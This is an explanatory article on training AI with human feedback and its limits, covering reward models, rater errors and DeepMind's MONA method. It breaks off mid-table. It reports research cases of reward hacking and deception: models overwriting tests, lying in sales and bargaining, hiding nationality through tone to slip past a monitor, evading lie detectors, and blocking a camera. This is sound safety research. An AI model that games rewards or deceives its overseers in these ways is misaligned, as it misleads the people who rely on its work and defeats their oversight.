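# Human feedback as a training signal for capable AI models: what it can deter and what it cannot reliably catch

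## How people's judgements become a training signal

In machine learning, human feedback means people's judgements of what an AI model does, which developers use as the reward in training. It suits goals that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula. For example, most people can read two answers and say which is more helpful. The usual technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In reinforcement learning, a model acts and receives a number called the reward, and training makes actions with high rewards more likely. In RLHF, the reward comes from people's ratings, usually through a second model that predicts them. OpenAI named RLHF as the training method when it announced ChatGPT, as Nathan Lambert recounts in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

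The method assumes that raters can tell good work from bad. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked what happens when they can't. Her *Techniques for enhancing human feedback* starts with a model trained to maximise quarterly profit. A sufficiently intelligent model might find that the easiest way to achieve a high profit figure is to steal money, manipulate whoever keeps the records, or capture the regulators so that the company can ship shoddy products. In the extreme case, it might gain enough power to tamper with the instruments that measure its success. Cotra thought it "significantly safer" to have people inspect each action and rate how good it is likely to be, all things considered.

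Cotra argued that such ratings "could potentially" deter blatant wrongdoing, since a rater who sees the model stealing will mark the action down however much it earns. She thought they could potentially also reward conduct that a profit figure ignores, such as explaining why a proposed action will be beneficial. But they miss wrongdoing that the rater cannot follow. A model trained this way might avoid open theft and still enter "abstruse and complicated financial contracts which effectively constitute theft". Raters could mark down everything they don't understand, but Cotra expected the resulting models to be much less valuable. She reported no experiments and was arguing for funding other people to run them.

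The text belonged to Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, which offered up to $1 million per project over as much as two years. Enhancing human feedback was one of four research directions, alongside measuring risks, interpretability (working out what goes on inside a neural network) and truthful AI. In the introduction, Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal listed several ways in which rewards from human evaluators could fail, and distinguished two that are easily confused. The consequences of a behaviour may be too difficult or slow for people to evaluate, or a model may have acquired bad objectives and deceive its evaluators deliberately. Cotra's financial contracts example requires only the first problem, since evaluators can't properly judge behaviour beyond some level of complexity, even if the model isn't trying to deceive them. Open Philanthropy (2025)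 still listed "Reward hacking of human oversight" among the research areas in a later call.

A *result metric* is a measured result, such as quarterly profit, used as reward without any judgement of how the model achieved it. *Approval* is a rater's judgement of how good an action is likely to be, made before its results are known. For example, a manager might read and score a proposed contract before anyone signs it. Ordinary ratings of chatbot answers are close to approval, because the rater sees the whole answer but not what later happens to the person who relies on it.

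*Reward hacking* means getting a high reward in a way the designers would reject if they understood it. Human approval can be hacked just as a profit figure can. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. Instead, it placed its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping, and the people watching the video rated this as success.

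### Where the method came from

For years before 2017, people had trained software agents by scoring their actions, mostly on simple tasks. But a deep reinforcement learning system may need thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to grade. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) got around this by having people judge a small sample and training a neural network to predict their judgements of the rest. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, typically in three to five seconds. The system learned Atari games and simulated robot movements from feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

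In their best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips. Training took about 900 comparisons and under an hour of a person's time, while the robot accumulated some 70 hours of simulated experience. OpenAI staff also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the same trick by hand, and got a less elegant flip.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) then applied the method to language in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, training models to summarise Reddit posts. Raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method to whatever customers typed into OpenAI's interface,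 producing InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT.

By 2026, human ratings are one training signal among several. Lambert calls RLHF "just one piece of post-training", alongside rewards from automatic checks, such as checks of mathematical answers. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) notes that the preference labels themselves may come from language models. The recipe for the open model *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses an existing reward model for its RLHF stage and collects no new human labels.

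### From comparisons to scores

Ouyang and colleagues described how InstructGPT was trained with human feedback. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good responses, and the developers trained GPT-3 to imitate them so that it could at least attempt the task. This starting model then produced between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and a rater ranked them. A single ranking of nine responses provides 36 pairwise comparisons. Developers often use rankings and comparisons because people give them more consistently than absolute marks. Christiano and colleagues found this especially on tasks of continuous movement.

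Next comes the *reward model*, a model trained to predict raters' judgements, which then scores outputs in their place. It takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number. To connect these numbers with the comparisons, developers assume that the probability of a rater preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores $r_A$ and $r_B$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

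Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This is called the Bradley-Terry model. It is closely related to the Elo rating in chess, in which the gap between two players' points gives the odds of a win. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that a rater picks A is $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 73%.

Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices. The loss for each pair is $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the reward model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B, so a surprising choice changes the scores much more than an expected one.

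The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score leaves all the predictions the same, so developers fix the zero point by convention, for instance by giving the human-written examples an average score of 0. A comparison can therefore show that a rater preferred A to B, but not that both were unacceptable. In the 2017 experiments, raters could also declare two clips impossible to compare, and Christiano and colleagues left those pairs out of the data. That is sensible for a video game, but for the actions Cotra worried about, it means that a rater's honest "I can't tell" would have no effect on the reward.

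To allow for mistakes, Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95% however large the gap in scores. This handles slips of attention, which average out over enough comparisons. *Systematic errors*, which raters make repeatedly in the same direction, don't average out, and the reward model learns them as preferences because it can't distinguish them from preferences.

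### From scores to behaviour

In the last stage, the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to raise the expected score. The reward model is the only source of feedback during this stage. The 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used, for example, had no human labels. Developers can then collect human comparisons of the newly trained model's responses and fit a new reward model.

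It would be risky to maximise the score and nothing else, since the model may then exploit the reward model's errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it. The standard objective subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) \,\right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

In this formula, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the starting model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and is zero when they are identical. The penalty for a single response is $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. If training has made a response ten times more likely than it was at the start, its score falls by about $2.3\beta$. Stiennon and colleagues say the term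 keeps the model from collapsing onto one kind of output and keeps its outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on.

The developer's choice of $\beta$ makes a large difference. Lambert derives the policy that would maximise this objective exactly. It multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. If two responses' scores differ by one point, a $\beta$ of 0.5 multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring one by $e^2$, about 7. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $e^{10}$, about 22,000. Real training runs only approach this optimum, which doesn't depend on *why* a response scored well. The penalty doesn't measure quality either, so it is close to zero for a wrong answer that the starting model would readily have given.

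### What designers want, what raters say, what the reward model predicts

Casual descriptions of RLHF tend to merge three different things. The first is what the designers want, such as a summary that conveys the post faithfully. The second is what raters say when shown two summaries. The third is the reward model's prediction of what raters would say, and training optimizes only this prediction.

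The InstructGPT reward models predicted the choices of the raters whose judgements they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other raters 69.6% of the time. The raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so on ordinary responses the reward model predicted a rater's choice nearly as well as another rater would have.

That holds for ordinary responses. Stiennon and colleagues tested less ordinary ones by training a series of summarisers against an early version of their reward model, with progressively weaker drift penalties. Raters liked the summaries better after light optimisation. With more optimisation, their ratings fell while the predicted score kept rising, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. One sample in OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) condenses a polite question about taking up gymnastics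 at 28 into a string that begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ends in profanity.

Automatic metrics matched raters' judgements less well than the reward model did. ROUGE, a score based on word overlap with a human-written summary, agreed with raters about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained by imitation, and about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from models trained with human feedback. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised directly for ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a lower level than when they optimised for the reward model. This gives some support for preferring learned judgements to a simple metric, though the task was one where anyone could check the summary by reading the post.

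The gap between what designers want and what raters say is harder to measure, because the measurements come from the raters themselves. In an earlier OpenAI project, raters often gave high marks to summaries that the researchers thought were average, and the models trained on those ratings reflected this. For the 2020 work, the team hired about 80 contractors, paid them by the hour so they had no financial reason to rush, and talked with them individually by video. Raters then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

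Raters were still biased toward longer summaries, and the models' summaries grew to the maximum length allowed. The reward model had a stronger bias toward length than people did. When an edit both improved and shortened a summary, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the largest reward model tested scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Correcting for length reduced the preference for the larger model's summaries over the human-written ones from 70% to 65%, so most of the gain did not come from length.

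In the summarisation project, researchers could fix bad ratings because they could recognise a good summary and correct the raters. With Cotra's contracts, there may be nobody who can do that. The two gaps therefore need different repairs. When the reward model departs from the raters, fresh ratings expose the difference, and anyone who reads the gymnastics summary can provide them. But raters approved of what they saw when the robot hand only seemed to grasp, so a reward model that predicted their approval perfectly would have entrenched the behaviour further, as would another thousand comparisons from the same camera. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene so that the evaluators could judge depth.

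## What a rating of the action can deter

A stolen dollar raises a profit figure as much as an earned one. A developer could subtract something for theft, but would have to define theft, find out when it happened, and do the same for bribery, false advertising and any other misconduct that might raise profits. A rater can mark down a theft even if the rating instructions don't mention theft. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to infer what each user wanted and to consider truthfulness and potential harm, relying partly on "their best judgment".

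For a rating to deter an act, several things have to go right:

1. The act, or something like it, comes up in training. InstructGPT's training prompts rarely contained false premises, and the model sometimes went along with them afterwards. When the researchers asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that there were many theories.
2. The rater sees the act, and not only its result or the model's account of it.
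3. The rater recognises the act as bad.
4. The rater marks it down by enough to outweigh its attractions. A rater may notice a false claim and still prefer the answer because the rest of it is so useful.
5. The lesson carries over to cases that nobody rates. InstructGPT could follow instructions in French and answer questions about code, although both were a tiny part of its training data. But a model that behaves well in chat may still misbehave when it works as an agent.

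### How often raters must recognise a theft

Suppose that a model can either do honest work, to which raters give 4 points, or steal. A theft that the rater doesn't recognise looks like unusually good work and gets 10 points. A theft that the rater recognises gets −50. If $p$ is the chance of recognition, the expected rating of theft is

$$10(1-p) - 50p = 10 - 60p$$

This is less than 4 when $p$ is above 10%. Raters can therefore miss most thefts and still deter theft, if they severely punish the ones they catch. If they recognise open theft half the time, its expected rating is −20. But a financial contract of the kind Cotra described amounts to theft, and if raters recognise it as theft only 2% of the time, its expected rating is 8.8. That is more than twice the rating of honest work, so training would favour the contract.

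One response is to increase the penalty. At a recognition rate of 2%, a penalty worse than −290 would make the dishonest contract the worse choice. But this assumes that raters never mistake honest work for theft. If they also condemn 2% of honest contracts, a penalty of −290 reduces the expected rating of honest work to about −1.9, while the dishonest contract still averages 4. When raters can't tell the two apart, no penalty is large enough to deter theft, because it falls on both equally often.

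The example also assumes raters give marks. If they only compare pairs of actions, they can't impose a severe penalty. Suppose raters almost always prefer the theft when they don't recognise it, and the honest work when they do. Raters then prefer theft in most comparisons until $p$ reaches about 50%. A reward model that can't predict which thefts raters will recognise would score theft above honest work up to that point, so the threshold is five times as high as it was with marks.

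Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that the recognition rate $p$ stays fixed. Each percentage-point drop in recognition raises the expected rating of a theft by 0.6 points, so training favours the thefts that raters tend to miss. A rate measured before training may therefore overstate how often raters will recognise theft afterwards.

Cundy and Gleave (2025) ran an experiment with almost the same structure in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. In one of their examples, a finance chief asks an AI system whether anything unusual has happened, and the system can admit or deny that an app recommended unsuitable content to children. Simulated raters valued an undetected lie at 2, the truth at 1 and a detected lie at −1. A lie counted as detected if a lie detector that read the model's internal activity flagged it.

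By the arithmetic above, lying should stop being worthwhile once the detector catches more than a third of lies. But a model trained by reinforcement learning on its own attempts lied in over 85% of its answers unless the detector caught at least roughly 70% to 75% of lies. The detector tended to miss certain kinds of lies, so training could shift the model towards those. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model (the $\beta$ term) also reduced lying when the detector caught about 70% of lies. Training on a fixed set of written answers, rather than the model's own attempts, kept deception under 25% at realistic detection rates.

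Deterrence also depends on how well honest work is rewarded. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model on programming problems that it could either solve or cheat on by overwriting the tests. Cheating earned 3.5 points, but a 3-point penalty applied 90% of the time reduced the expected reward to 0.8. Honest attempts succeeded only about 35% of the time, but their expected reward was still higher, at about 1.25, even after the monitor had wrongly penalised some of them. Without a monitor, 100% of training runs ended in cheating, and including easier problems reduced this to 60%. In the theft example, including easier problems would correspond to raising the 4 points for honest work.

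Wong and colleagues also found that light or infrequent penalties didn't stop the cheating at all. Simulated monitors that made errors at random did as well as, or better than, real monitors of similar or higher accuracy, which suggests that errors that follow a pattern do more damage than the same number of random errors. More capable AI judges suppressed more of the cheating, although all the judges had scored similarly in a test before training. These judges were language models, so the results apply to human raters only by analogy.

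### When the reward is a sale, a vote or a profit

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open models, each with about 8 billion parameters, to win over simulated audiences. They told the models to stay truthful and had them write sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news articles. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between two versions of each message, and the researchers trained the model on the version most of them picked. In a second variant, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the models' messages about new products, candidates and articles for signs of harm.

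The table gives some results for the second variant. The win rate is how often the audience preferred the trained model's message to one the same model wrote before training.

| Task and model | Win rate | Harm | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
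| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Harm increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm; the exception is in the last row. Most absolute rates remained low. The results were weaker when El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar data instead of by biography. With these demographic descriptions, misrepresentation in sales and populism in elections still rose by almost a fifth on average, but election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The gains in persuasiveness transferred to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 56% of 925 comparisons.

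One trained model advertised a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, which the product description never mentioned. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they couldn't have caught this. El and Zou note that real users might know better and penalise fabrication. Their experiment is therefore good evidence about rewarding success when nobody checks the claims. It doesn't show that ratings from the same audience would have worked any better, since customers who can't recognise a false claim won't mark it down.

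Bargaining is a cleaner case because the reward can be profit itself. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), language models haggled over goods such as rice and soap. Each seller had a lowest acceptable price and each buyer a highest one, and the reward was the share of the gap between the two prices that the agent captured. When the agent knew the other side's limit, training shifted the price in its favour by about 45% of the gap for buyers and 35% to 47% for sellers. In one version, the trained seller pushed the average price above what the goods were worth to the buyer, who lost money on the deal.

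The agents also became less honest. An AI judge that could see both sides' real limits scored their honesty from 0, for outright lies, to 4, for being fully helpful even against their own interest. Scores fell by 0.35 for trained buyers and by up to 0.72 for trained sellers, although the reward had no term for deception. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained only one small model, and the exact scores depended on the judge, but a second judge also found that honesty fell at all four price levels tested.

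Rewarding results doesn't always encourage deception. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a model with an incentive to deceive did so 51% of the time before any further training. Rewarding it for outcomes produced no clear increase, though the training may have been too limited to reveal one. One form of fine-tuning for honesty reduced the rate to 40%. Rewarding results probably encourages deception when deceiving improves the measured result and the model can discover this during training, but the size of the effect varies a lot.

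### What ratings have reduced

InstructGPT is the best-known early test of human ratings on ordinary requests. For tasks such as summarising a text, where the answer should use only information from the input, Ouyang and colleagues found made-up facts in 41% of GPT-3's answers and 21% of InstructGPT's. One would expect ratings to reduce this sort of error, since the rater can check the answer against the input.

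The results for toxic language were more mixed. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful answer. Without that request, the two were about equally toxic, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic. This is probably because the researchers had asked raters to put helpfulness to the user first during training, even if the request was potentially harmful. Raters could recognise that a text was toxic and still reward the model for following instructions. The researchers asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

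InstructGPT was also no less biased than GPT-3 on two standard tests, which compare the probabilities a model gives to paired sentences. Raters may have had little chance to correct this, because a tendency across many answers is hard to see in the answers to a single prompt.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of ratings, because InstructGPT had also learned from human-written examples. A version trained on the examples alone was the least toxic of the models, though raters liked its answers least. The ratings may therefore have made the model more useful without reducing its toxicity further.

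A more recent paper, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to measuring the effect of the ratings themselves. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated responses to gender-related prompts, many of them from safety tests. The responses came from a model without safety filters, so there was plenty of visible misbehaviour to rate. The researchers then used the toxicity ratings to fine-tune seven models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The models' toxicity score fell by 0.242 after fine-tuning.

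Another comparison makes it more likely that the ratings caused the fall in toxicity after fine-tuning, though other causes are possible. Ali and colleagues trained some models on women's ratings and others on the same number of men's ratings. Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and the models trained on women's ratings ended up less toxic, by 0.035 on the same score. The effect is small, but it shows that a difference in what raters regard as bad can affect what the model does.

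More detailed ratings also reduced toxicity more. It fell by 0.242 with a five-point scale, 0.225 with a three-point scale and 0.198 with a yes or no. This fits the theft example, in which comparisons lose information about how bad an act is, although the yes-or-no version also left out neutral ratings and so had less data. Keeping every rating worked better than following the majority (0.158) or using only unanimous cases (0.039). Raters disagreed to some degree in about 85% of cases, so requiring unanimity discards most of the warnings. It also leaves much less data to train on, which probably explains part of the weaker result.

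Toxic language is a favourable case for ratings because the offence is usually visible in the text. Deception is harder to rate because a misleading remark can look ordinary. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a seller who calls a small house "quite spacious". Across the paper's four dialogue tasks, models already trained with RLHF deceived at an average rate of 43%. The researchers then fine-tuned a model with a reward that penalised it for leaving the listener with false beliefs, and deception fell by 77.6% compared with other instruction-tuned models. A penalty aimed at deception can therefore work where general ratings have left much of it in place. However, to calculate that penalty, the researchers needed the facts about the house, which a rater reading an ordinary conversation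 often wouldn't have.

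## Rating each step before its results are known

A rater can learn the facts about a house by waiting until the buyer has moved in, and then judge the sales conversation by its results. This is *hindsight* feedback. The ratings Cotra proposed rely on *foresight*, because raters give them before seeing any results.

A rater who scores a step before its results are known has to predict them, and a persuasive model can distort the prediction. Waiting for the results avoids the guesswork, but it rewards everything the model did to produce them. Suppose a model gains control of a company's accounts in January and reports a record profit in March. A rater who judges the quarter by the March figure also rewards the model for gaining that control. If the rater had needed to approve the January step on its own merits, they would probably have asked why the model needed the accounts.

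The foresight approach goes back at least to 2014, when Paul Christiano, later lead author on the Atari experiments, proposed *approval-directed agents*. Such an agent estimates how highly a person would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the one with the highest estimate. In chess, it would play the move its overseer thinks is best, even if it could see a better one. Christiano accepted this limitation because he expected mistakes to do less harm. An agent with a badly specified goal may work against its users and hide the problem from them, but an agent with a careless overseer would probably just do mediocre work. He also proposed making the overseers more capable as the agents improved.

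### How MONA works

In *MONA* (January 2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed this idea into a training method called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The rater looks ahead, but the training credits each action only with the reward and approval for that action, not with anything that happens later.

The method targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which the model gets an undeserved reward through two or more steps, none of which is enough alone. For example, it might take over the accounts and then misreport the profit. A step is whatever the model does between one response from its environment and the next, such as one turn of a conversation. In *single-step reward hacking*, one bad action earns a high reward by itself, as when a chatbot flatters the user. Multi-step hacks are usually harder to detect because early steps can undermine the checks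 on later ones or lead to situations that no rater has seen before.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ that maximises

$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\right]$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the expected sum of all later rewards up to the last step $T$, where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that can give distant rewards less weight. MONA removes the sum and puts approval in its place:

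$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i) + r^{A}(s_i,a_i)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the rater's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task.

Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. A rater scores the tests, and the reward for the program is the share of those tests it passes. Thorough tests earn 0.09 points, and the program then passes 70% of them, for a total of 0.79. Trivial tests earn 0.08, but a trivial program passes them all, for a total of 1.08. Ordinary reinforcement learning without discounting favours the trivial tests because their total is higher. MONA compares only the 0.09 and 0.08 at the test-writing step, so it favours the thorough tests. This works even if the rater doesn't know what the trivial tests are for, as long as the rater scores them slightly lower.

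Farquhar and colleagues use a diagram of causal influences to prove that MONA removes an agent's incentive to control later states and rewards. By their definition, an agent has an incentive to control something if a chain of influence runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that training maximises. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such chains run through every later state and reward. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval count towards the current action's score, so later states and rewards can't change that score, even though the action still affects them.

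The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by convincing a rater that a bad action will turn out well. The theorem also covers only what training rewards. A model might still pursue a long-term scheme because of goals it acquired in some other way, or because each step happened to look good to the rater.

### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three simple settings. Both methods used the same feedback on each step and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

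The coding experiment worked much like the example above. The model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave it room to improve. A second language model judged whether the tests were correct, but wasn't told to check how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, ordinary reinforcement learning had taught the model to cheat. Asked to sort a list, it wrote a program that returned the list unchanged, and repeated the same test ten times with a list that was already in order. The MONA-trained model called Python's sorting function. The cheating model scored higher on its own tests, but the MONA-trained model did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

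It is less clear why MONA led to thorough tests. If the judge had scored only correctness, thorough and trivial tests would have earned the same score, and training with MONA would not have favoured either. David Lindner, one of the researchers, told Daniel Filan in the interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (2025) that he thought the judge probably favoured comprehensive tests somewhat anyway, much as a human rater would find ten identical tests odd. The team didn't run the experiment with a judge that scored correctness alone. MONA's success here therefore probably depended on the judge giving the preparatory step, writing trivial tests, at least a slightly lower score.

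In the loan experiment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. In the constructed data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With 1 point for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignores nationality can average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

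Ordinary reinforcement learning produced a model that beat this limit, while the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The tone of the model's summaries varied with nationality, and its decisions followed the tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the model's score dropped sharply. The MONA-trained model scored close to 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

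The monitor's penalties do not seem to be what taught the model to hide nationality. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, so that the model earned points for mentioning nationality, and the model still concealed it. They think the original model already tended to avoid the subject, which made tone the easier thing to learn.

In the camera experiment, an agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but an agent that blocked the camera with one box could push in both and score twice. The researchers calculated the approval from a policy that did the task as intended, so the agent had an ideal rater. Under MONA, it pushed in one box. As the researchers lengthened the horizon, so that training took more future steps into account, the agent blocked the camera more often. With a less accurate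 rater, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with very noisy approval, the researchers could find a horizon at which it performed well without cheating.

In a version with a neural network, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training and never after training with MONA. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed this from the team's published data. MONA also removed the cheating from an agent that always blocked the camera at the start of training. This is good evidence that MONA changes what training rewards, rather than just preventing the agent from discovering the trick.

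Lindner told Filan that the team had hoped for much more realistic demonstrations. Another experiment, in which agents bid against each other in auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to lead to collusion and MONA to prevent it, but the agents never settled into colluding under either method.

### When approval depends on results

MONA loses much of its protection if the approval depends on results. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a separate, frozen model make the loan decision from each summary, and used that decision's score as the approval. Reward hacking returned, with the model that wrote the summaries again learning to convey nationality through tone. The frozen model's decisions followed that signal, although nobody had trained it to cooperate.

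Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank ways of approving a step by how much they depend on results. The safest has raters ask whether the step would help if they had to finish the task themselves, though this rules out plans they could recognise as good but not carry out. In the main experiments, the team used the looser standard of how useful the step seems if the model will carry on from there. A rater could also consult a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. But the traders might notice the hidden nationality, bet correctly on a high score, and lead the rater to approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed. At the far end of the scale, the rater waits for the real result, and MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

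Raters can make the same mistake as the traders when they predict a plan's results. Filan put this objection to Lindner, building on an argument that the researcher Richard Ngo made in 2020. The mistake happens when a rater foresees that a plan will succeed but doesn't foresee the misconduct behind its success. For example, a rater may see that a new corporate structure will be profitable but miss the shady dealing that makes it so. A rater who foresaw both would reject the plan, and one who didn't foresee the success would have no reason to approve it.

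Lindner thought this combination was unlikely in a human rater, though he agreed it could arise with a prediction market. Cotra's financial contracts suggest it could be fairly common in business, since the profit may be much easier to see than the theft. If the model can do the damage by signing one contract, this is also a single-step hack, which MONA doesn't prevent.

In practice, the approval would often come from a reward model, which makes mistakes. Heath tried this in the camera setting with two small trained models, one predicting intended behaviour and the other predicting cheating, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. The best agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under ideal approval. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, against about a million in the original experiment. As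 he points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat, so it is too early to say whether MONA still prevents cheating when the approval is learned.

### What MONA leaves out and what it costs

Even in the coding experiment, the model sometimes found a single-step hack, which was to write a program that listed the expected answer to each test. The researchers discouraged this with a penalty for long programs. In a post about the work, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah argue that replacing multi-step hacks with single-step ones is still progress, because one action offers fewer ways to tamper with the evaluation and does less damage. The developer can also choose how much the model does before each rating.

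That choice matters most for agents that work for a long time. Lindner told Filan that RLHF for chatbots is already close to MONA, since developers typically train on ratings of single responses. He suggested that raters of a research agent might judge its approach after an hour instead of its result after a day. He would make each step as long as possible without giving the model enough time to cause catastrophic harm. Longer steps allow better strategies but also give the model more room to deceive the rater within a step.

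A reader of the post asked whether an agent trained this way would learn to please its judges without getting anything done. One of the researchers answered with the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. An inattentive rater might approve a mistaken click on the menu, but would then approve going back, and would be unlikely to make the same mistake again straight away. The agent might be inefficient but still useful. He also recommended letting the rater see the immediate effect of each click, which would prevent many simple errors. Approval can therefore take into account what happens right after an action, as long as it doesn't depend on how the whole task turns out.

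MONA will usually earn less measured reward than ordinary reinforcement learning, because it doesn't maximise the total. In the coding experiment this was harmless, since the extra reward came from cheating. But when the reward is accurate, earning less of it means performing worse. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have produced AlphaGo's move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which top players at first took for a blunder.

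MONA can still produce an agent that is better than its rater. Farquhar and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which the approval for an action is exactly the total reward that an expert would earn from the resulting position. At each step, the agent then picks the action that maximises the immediate reward plus what the expert would earn afterwards. A standard result in reinforcement learning implies that an agent that always does this earns at least as much as the expert from any starting point. Lindner gave another reason for optimism, that he can recognise an excellent research proposal he wouldn't have thought of himself. Filan suggested measuring the effect by training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgement and seeing how far it surpassed the amateur.

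The researchers didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could probably still detect and correct reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm, and advised more monitoring first. But they expected this approach to stop working as models became more capable, partly because training against a monitor can teach a model to evade it, as happened in the lie-detector experiment.

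### The case for hindsight

Some bad actions look good until their results are known. In *RLHS*, short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that advise shoppers. The chatbot could see a table of product features that the customer couldn't. Customers got a utility of 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. For a suitable product, the utility was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

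Liang and colleagues argue that immediate ratings are unreliable because the chatbot can change what the customer expects. Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and buying a television is worth 1 if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. If the customer thinks there is a 30% chance that it does, the expected value is $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$. If the chatbot convinces the customer that the chance is 90%, the expected value rises to 0.8, although the television hasn't changed. In hindsight feedback, a simulator predicts what would happen after the purchase, and the rater sees this before giving a rating. The simulator's prompt can leave out the conversation, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating.

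During training, a language model played both the customer and the simulator. Under immediate feedback, customer satisfaction rose as training went on, while utility fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot trained this way claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did, while the chatbot trained with hindsight said that none of the options had it.

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots with 200 people. Participants rated the service once after deciding whether to buy a product and again after buyers had learned whether it met their requirements. The researchers measured regret by whether buyers chose to return the product.

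| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
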